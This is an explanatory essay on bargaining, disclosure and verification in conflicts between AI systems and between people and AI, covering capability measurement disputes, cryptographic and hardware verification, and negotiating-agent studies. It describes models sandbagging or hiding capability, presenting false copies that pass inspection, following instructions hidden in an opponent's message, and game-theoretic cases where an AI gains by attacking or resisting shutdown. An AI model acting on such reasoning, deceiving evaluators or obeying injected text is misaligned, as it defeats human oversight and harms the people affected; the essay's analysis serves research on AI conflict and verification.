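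The AI cannot avoid this by staying silent after it learns that the defender is strong, because the attacker would then make a major attack on a strong defender. The AI would have to commit to silence before learning the defender's strength, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

In this example, unravelling works perfectly and causes a major attack half the time, partly because the two sides have no way to settle. Suppose a weak defender could accept a minor attack and give the attacker 1. The attacker would get 3, as much as from a major attack, and the defender would keep 1. The defender would then average 2, the same as without the AI. So a settlement could at best undo the harm, and only if the attacker kept to it.

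Better information can also hurt the defender when the attacker never sees it. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, the AI privately advises the defender. Without advice, the defender avoids a risky guess about the state of the world and gets a payoff of 3. With advice, it can guess correctly, but the attacker expects this and changes its move, which reduces the defender's payoff to 2.

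These examples prove that such harm is possible but don't show how common it would be. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broader class of games in which the party receiving the information would use it to drive a harder bargain. In these games, a party that can disclose evidence may end up worse off than if it had none, but only in some equilibria.

### Fighting before disclosure is possible

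Early AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or make a promise the rival can check. Clifton points out that they would then be little better than people at solving these problems. A system might be able to design a more transparent successor, but could fall dangerously behind its rivals if the work took a long time.

More advanced systems might also fail to reveal how willing they are to fight. That willingness could depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations, which require a lot of computation, of how the system would act in different situations. Clifton raises this possibility for complex AI civilizations in the far future.

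Partial improvements in credibility could make conflict worse. Suppose a system gains 10 if its target gives in to a threat, and loses 20 if the target refuses and the system has to carry the threat out. Threatening is worthwhile only if the target gives in more than two-thirds of the time. If targets often doubt the system's word and give in only 60% of the time, it makes no threats. If stronger commitments raise this to 80%, threatening becomes worthwhile, and the system has to carry out one threat in five. Clifton reports a similar result from some internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies AI conflict, in which greater credibility could increase the losses from conflict.

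Private information may not be the most important problem. DiGiovanni leaves it out of a 2026 model, reasoning that including it probably would not change which measures against AI conflict look most promising. The model also does not assume that rivals correctly predict each other's commitments, so they can lock in incompatible demands. Clifton suggests that systems could reduce this danger by committing in advance to bargain again if their first demands prove incompatible. That would help only if their commitments about the second round were compatible.

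## Can one AI system verify what another can do?

A stag's body limits how deep his roar can be, but the owner of an AI system can alter, copy or replace the system, and a rival may see no difference from outside. Verifiable disclosure between AI systems involves four problems. The rivals need a measure that predicts who would win their particular dispute. They need to know that the system they test is the one that would act. A strong system needs a way to show its strength without giving away secrets. And each system needs a fairly accurate idea of its own ability before it can disclose it.

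### What a test can prove

A system that breaks into a well-defended practice network can probably break into similar ones. The result is close to an index signal, because a system without the ability could not produce it unless someone secretly helped it or gave it the answer.

A rival learns much less from a failed test than from a passed one. Passing proves that a system has at least the ability tested, but a system that fails may be capable of more than it showed. It may have had too little time or computing power, poor instructions, or no access to a tool it would have in a real conflict. It may also have underperformed on purpose.

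This is a smaller problem when better results bring a system better terms, because it then has a reason to show its best. But a system that plans a surprise attack gains by looking weak, and so does a company that wants to stay below a capability limit.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, leading AI companies were discussing how to slow the development of more capable models, and needed a measure they would all accept. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

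A language model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

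OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

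Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

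| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rival judging by loss would rate the first three as equal and GPT-4.5 as the strongest, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

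Loss is also easy to game. Kaplan argued that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives any token with a Z a probability of zero.

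A less extreme version would also work. Suppose one token in 100 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a billion. Each then has a loss of 20.7, which raises the average loss by about 0.2. At the pace of OpenAI's models before 2026, that would hide about nine years of progress.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors would notice anything so crude. Auditors could read the training programs and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. It would be harder to say what counts as gaming if a company made a change that might have an innocent purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, ideally alongside other measures, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's proposal does not name a third party.

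Rivals that settle a conflict by measuring ability would more often be tempted to overstate their ability than to understate it. A system that wants better terms could lower its loss by training on the test text. To prevent this, someone would have to keep the text secret from both sides.

Observers cannot currently tell which AI companies are ahead by comparing their models' losses, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

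Even then, a score would not predict who would win a conflict. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no existing measure has a natural unit of ability. Raising your chance of beating someone on a maths test from 50% to 73%, and then to 88%, does not mean gaining one unit of mathematical ability each time. A score for a single model also leaves out how many copies its owner can run, which could matter as much in a conflict as the number of fighters on each side.

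### Public trials

Rivals could instead agree on a set of tasks and publish how each system does. METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses such tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

Such trials become less informative as models improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that as models solved most of the tasks, the estimates depended more on how researchers analysed the results. Correcting one mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

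A trial with few tasks is also imprecise and easy to prepare for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's time horizon considerably. If a model solves 7 of 14 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. Many of the 14 tasks involved cybersecurity or training other models, which companies already train their systems to do. A high score may therefore be little help in predicting the outcome of a dispute that depends on other skills.

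### A neutral evaluator

An evaluator that both sides trust could examine a system's secrets and report only how strong it is. METR did something similar at Anthropic, though it measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not strength in a conflict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they relied on the removed evidence.

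An evaluator can protect a system's secrets, but the rival then has to take the evaluator's word, which is easier if the evaluator is independent and saw everything it needed. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Using several evaluators would make it harder for one mistaken or biased report to mislead a rival.

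### Simulated conflicts

A simulated fight is a more direct test of who would win a dispute than a general score is. In 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held a tournament of simulated dogfights between AI pilots from eight teams. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot 5–0.

The result depended partly on the rules of the simulation. The AI pilots had perfect information about where their opponents were, which real pilots don't have. The winner also relied on head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules prohibit because of the risk of collision. Rivals with different strengths would probably disagree about such rules, since each would want the simulation to favour its own strengths.

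Unlike a duel between champions, a simulated fight can be run many times. After 100 fights, the standard error of a system's win rate is at most 5 percentage points, so luck matters much less. But repetition cannot correct a simulation that leaves out something important. A system that fights at full strength also reveals its tactics to its rival, unless the fights run on a sealed computer that reports only the winner.

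### Inspecting a copy

A rival could also test a copy of a system for as long as it liked, but the owner might supply a different system instead. Supplying a weaker one would hide the real system's strength. Exaggerating that strength is harder because the owner would need to obtain a stronger system, though it could borrow one or be unable to afford to run it for long.

Promises are much easier to fake than capabilities. A system that would break its agreements could present a false copy of itself that always keeps them. Even a true copy might recognize that it was being inspected and behave differently.

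The rival could insist on reading the code on the machine the other system communicates from. That would show what the machine was running, but a more powerful version, or thousands more copies, could be running elsewhere. Inspection is also risky for the system that allows it, because the rival can keep a copy of the code or search it for weaknesses.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can link a result to a particular model without revealing the model. The owner first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The rival then sets a task, and the owner returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that a model with that fingerprint produced the answer from that input, but reveals nothing else about the weights.

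Such proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. An agent might need 1,000 runs for a long task, and proving them one after another at 15 minutes each would take about ten days.

Spot checks would be quicker. Suppose the owner records every run in a form it cannot change later, and the rival then asks for proof of 60 runs chosen at random. If the owner had secretly used another model in 5% of the runs, it would have about a 5% chance of going undetected.

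A proof does not show that the owner will use the same model in a conflict. It also doesn't rule out that a person wrote part of the solution into the input, so the rival has to see or control the input as well.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a certificate that identifies the program. Nvidia's AI chips have offered this feature since the H100 generation. This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the rival has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering.

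That second kind of trust is a particular problem between rivals, because each usually controls its own machines. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. It extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including keys used to sign certificates. Rivals could reduce the risk by keeping the machines in a building that a third party guards.

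Neither certificates nor cryptographic proofs can show that an owner has no other, more powerful system. Rivals would need some way to account for each other's computing power to rule that out.

### Does a system know its own strength?

A system that misjudges its own abilities can mislead a rival unintentionally. In 2025 Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. After failures, some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others did not.

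Similar overconfidence could prevent a settlement, as it can when two states both expect to win, although these predictions were not about fights. Sharing test results could help, but only if the systems revised their estimates in response.

Much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

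### What negotiating agents do with information

Two 2026 studies tested how disclosure affects AI agents that bargain over a price. They show what happens when one agent learns something about another that it could exploit, but they don't test how agents settle conflicts by strength. If the talks fail, both agents keep what they had, and neither can take the goods by force. The private information is about what a deal is worth to each side, not who would win a fight.

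Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied how much each agent knew about the others while keeping the markets and rules the same. They tested ten models, with copies of the same model playing both sides in the main experiments. Agents given "coarse" information learned only a rough fact about the others, such as which goods they preferred or whether any profitable deal existed, while agents given "full" information learned exact values and costs.

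In one game, two agents traded two kinds of resource in 90 markets. Full information raised Claude Sonnet 5 agents' total gains from 72% to 86% of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol agents' total gains from 98% to 91%. For GPT-6 Sol and some other models, the drop coincided with more counteroffers that increased the proposer's gain but reduced the total.

In another game, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item. The researchers scored an equal split of the gains as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. If the item is worth 80 to the buyer and 40 to the seller, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 75 scores 0.44. When the agents could exchange up to six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

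Total gains fell most in an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Full information reduced the gains from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. Suppose a buyer who values an item at 80 learns that it is worth 40 to the seller, and bids 45. If the seller reasons the same way and asks for 75, they miss a deal that suited both. AI systems that know each other's strength could likewise make incompatible demands.

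In the trading and bargaining games, the agents could also choose what to reveal in conversation. But the experimenters supplied the "coarse" and "full" information, which was always true, so the agents did not have to verify it. The results suggest that perfect verification would not guarantee a settlement. Some models did better when told only that a deal was possible than when given full information.

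In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured what an agent loses by revealing its limit. The agents negotiated for simulated clients in 1,764 scenarios, such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The other side followed fixed rules. If an agent revealed the worst terms its client would accept, the other side offered those terms and would not improve them.

Liu scored a deal at the client's limit as 0 and the best deal a faithful agent could get as 1. A simple rule-based agent that kept its client's limit secret averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit and changed nothing else, the average fell to 0.00. For a seller who would accept $400 and could get at most $500, the average price would fall from about $470 to $400.

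This is the loss from disclosing a limit to an opponent that exploits it fully. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know about, so the loss against them would probably be smaller.

Liu also tested 17 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The models revealed their client's limit in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In some scenarios, the other side hid an instruction in its message to reveal private details or accept an offer, and the models followed it in 5–57% of these cases. A rival might therefore learn an AI system's secrets by talking to it, even without an agreed inspection.

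## What follows if the expected result of a fight sets the terms of a settlement?

Two rivals that know each other's strength still have to choose among the settlements that both prefer to fighting. One way is to start from each side's disagreement point, which is what it expects to get if they reach no agreement. If they would otherwise fight, the disagreement points depend on their strength.

### Nash's solution

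In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the settlement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal (its disagreement point). In the earlier example of two states disputing a territory worth 100, A has a 70% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10, so fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. If A gets x, the product of the gains is (x − 60)(80 − x), which peaks when x is 70. So A gets 70 and B gets 30, and each gains 10, half of the 20 that a war would have destroyed.

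The shares match the odds of winning only because both sides would suffer equal losses in a war. In general, A's share is 70 plus half the amount by which B's losses would exceed A's. A side can therefore improve its terms by gaining the ability to do more harm, even if it is no more likely to win. Suppose A acquires a weapon that would double B's losses from 10 to 20. A's share rises to 75. If B then does the same to A, the terms return to 70–30, but a war would now destroy 40 instead of 20.

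### The incentive to arm

Rivals that expect to settle on these terms have a reason to become stronger first. Suppose that spending 5 on weapons raises a side's chance of winning by ten percentage points. These are the payoffs after the settlement, minus any spending, with A's first:

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | 70, 30 | 60, 35 |
| **A arms** | 75, 20 | 65, 25 |

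Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. If only A arms, it gains 10 and uses up 5. If both arm, the odds are the same as before and the two sides together lose 10, half of what they would lose in a war. If they both arm before each of two settlements, they lose as much as they would in one war.

Arming would be just as tempting if the two sides always fought, but a settlement makes it less dangerous. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) show in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* that peace talks can therefore lead to more wars. In their model, two sides secretly decide whether to arm. Each then demands a share of a prize, and they fight if the demands add up to more than the whole. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a war destroys 20 of it, an armed side beats an unarmed one 80% of the time, and arming costs 9. By their formulas, each side arms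 half the time, and war breaks out only when both have armed, which is 25% of the time.

Now suppose that direct talks let one in ten armed pairs settle. If sides still armed only half the time, an armed side would fight less often than before, and arming would become the better choice. Arming would remain the better choice until enough others armed that an armed side again fought half the time. This happens when 56% of sides arm, and war then breaks out in 28% of disputes.

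A mediator can avoid this problem by keeping secrets. Each side tells the mediator in confidence whether it has armed, and the mediator proposes terms that do not always reveal the answer. An armed side would insist on 64 if it knew its opponent was unarmed, but it will sometimes accept 50 because it cannot tell. This makes staying unarmed more attractive. The mediator must also sometimes walk out when both sides claim to be armed, even though war follows, because otherwise unarmed sides would lie. In the same example, the best mediator reduces arming to 44% and war to 17%.

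These theoretical results apply when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive and neither side can check whether the other has armed. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming. Seeing an opponent's weapons does not guarantee peace, though. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to fight. Unless war is very costly or very cheap, some countries arm to attack, some arm to deter and some stay weak, and war remains possible in every period.

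### Terms that go out of date

Strength also changes for reasons unrelated to the dispute, such as economic growth. With the original costs of 10 each, A prefers a 70–30 settlement to war as long as its chance of winning is below 80%, and B prefers it as long as A's chance is above 60%. The settlement therefore holds if A's chance moves up to ten points from 70% in either direction. A 60–40 settlement would fail as soon as A became any stronger.

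A larger change can lead to a preventive war, as in the earlier example of a territory that yields 100 a year for two years, where A's chance of winning was about to rise from 30% to 90%. If it were going to rise only to 50%, B would do better to wait, because it could keep the whole 100 this year and expect 40 next year, for a total of 140, while attacking now would be worth 130. So a deal is possible if the shift is small enough.

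Goldstein argues that shifts in power between humans and AI could be large and sudden. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability abruptly, and they may help to build their own successors. Some bargains would themselves change each side's odds of winning a fight, and therefore the terms of the next bargain. An AI system would become stronger if people allowed it to improve itself, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch.

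The two sides may also disagree about the odds. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI systems will always obey, and therefore treat a human victory as certain. If the AI put its own chance of winning at even 30%, and each side would lose 10 by going to war, no division of a stake worth 100 would satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks a war between people and an AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return. War could therefore be more harmful to people than to the AI, which would give people worse terms under Nash's solution.

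Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, stopping AI systems from improving AI, and using war games to bring the two sides' estimates closer. A limit on growth would make each shift smaller, but it would work only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

### Could trade make peace worth more?

Trade could help by giving both sides more to lose. Suppose a war between A and B would also end trade worth 15 to each of them. Each side's cost of fighting rises from 10 to 25, and the bargaining range widens from 60–80 to 45–95. A 70–30 settlement would then hold until A's chance of winning reached 95%.

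In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems would need legal rights before they could trade with people on this basis. Today an AI system is its owner's property, so the owner can delete it or take whatever it earns. They model the resulting conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

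A right not to be shut down would not reliably solve this, because whatever the right gives the AI comes from humans. An AI that expects humans to exploit it can get 1,000 by fighting back, so humans must leave it more than that. Humans must also keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to share, but not if there is 3,999. Humans could also withdraw the right later.

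If AIs had the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, they and humans could both gain from trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have gained 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.

This total gives later gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange, which is plausible if the two sides trade many times a day. The rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because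 even when trade is better, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade.

People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI were better at every task. An AI that could earn 1,000 from an hour of research would do better to pay a person 50 to look after its servers for an hour than to do it itself. The AI would no longer gain from hiring the person if the energy or land that keeps them alive were worth more to it than their work.

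They accept that an AI able to win a war with almost no losses, and with nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to keep the peace. To stop AI systems from using their earnings to become that powerful, they would attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight.

### When people have little to bargain with

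In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) reaches a bleaker result with a model that has no trade or bargaining. An AI earns 1 in each period, but humans have a 1% chance per period of shutting it down. It values each period 1% less than the one before. Cooperating is worth about 50 to the AI, while taking over is worth 99 minus what it loses in the process. The AI gains by attacking if that loss is below 48.75. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if attacking would leave the AI worse off, because otherwise humans would expect an attack and try to shut it down first.

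The result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a takeover failed half the time and left the AI with nothing, attempting it would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than cooperating. Trade could also change the result. If trade doubled what the AI earned by cooperating, cooperating would be worth 100.5, more than even a certain and costless takeover.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, includes bargaining and asks whether peace would leave people better off than they were before AI. Nash's solution does not guarantee this, because it guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which here is the expected result of a fight. In a conflict with AI, people could lose things they had before AI existed. Both sides could therefore prefer a peaceful bargain to fighting even if the bargain left people worse off than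 they were before AI.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people gives them resources only if it needs their work or they could harm it. If it would lose a fifth of its productivity without human work, it will give up at most a fifth of all resources to keep that work. If it needs no human work, people can get a tenth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output. A tenth might be enough for people to live as well as before, but only if AI had made resources at least ten times as productive when people use them.

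Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that both kinds of leverage will shrink as AI becomes more capable. If they do, how well people live will depend on how much the AI cares about them, and trade will not make up for a lack of care.

### Is it fair for the strong to get more?

A settlement based on each side's odds of winning rewards strength, however a side acquired it, and ignores who has the better claim. If A's chance of winning were 95%, Nash's solution would give A 95 and B 5, even if B's people had always lived in the territory and A had just built a larger army.

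But terms that ignore the odds may not prevent a war, which would leave B worse off too. With a 70% chance of winning, A has reason to reject an equal split. Meirowitz and colleagues find that even a neutral mediator must offer armed sides better terms on average, because otherwise they would fight.

A settlement can still favour the weaker side somewhat. A would accept as little as 60, which would leave B with 40. The best mediator in Meirowitz and colleagues' model likewise gives armed sides no more than they would expect from fighting, which is partly why fewer sides arm. But if A grows stronger after a 60–40 settlement, it would expect to get more than 60 by fighting.

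Rivals could also agree to keep the terms fixed until one of them would rather fight than accept them. Under a 70–30 settlement, A would then gain nothing by spending 5 to raise its chance of winning from 70% to 80%, because war would be worth 70 to it, no more than the settlement. The agreement removes the reward for a small build-up but not for a large one.

B can get more than 40 only if something changes what A expects from refusing. Allies could promise to fight on B's side, or a court could enforce B's claim. If both sides respect ownership, B may be able to keep what it already holds without matching A's strength. Trade could also help. If it raised each side's losses from fighting to 25, A would accept as little as 45, so an equal split would become possible, but so would a settlement that left B with only 5.
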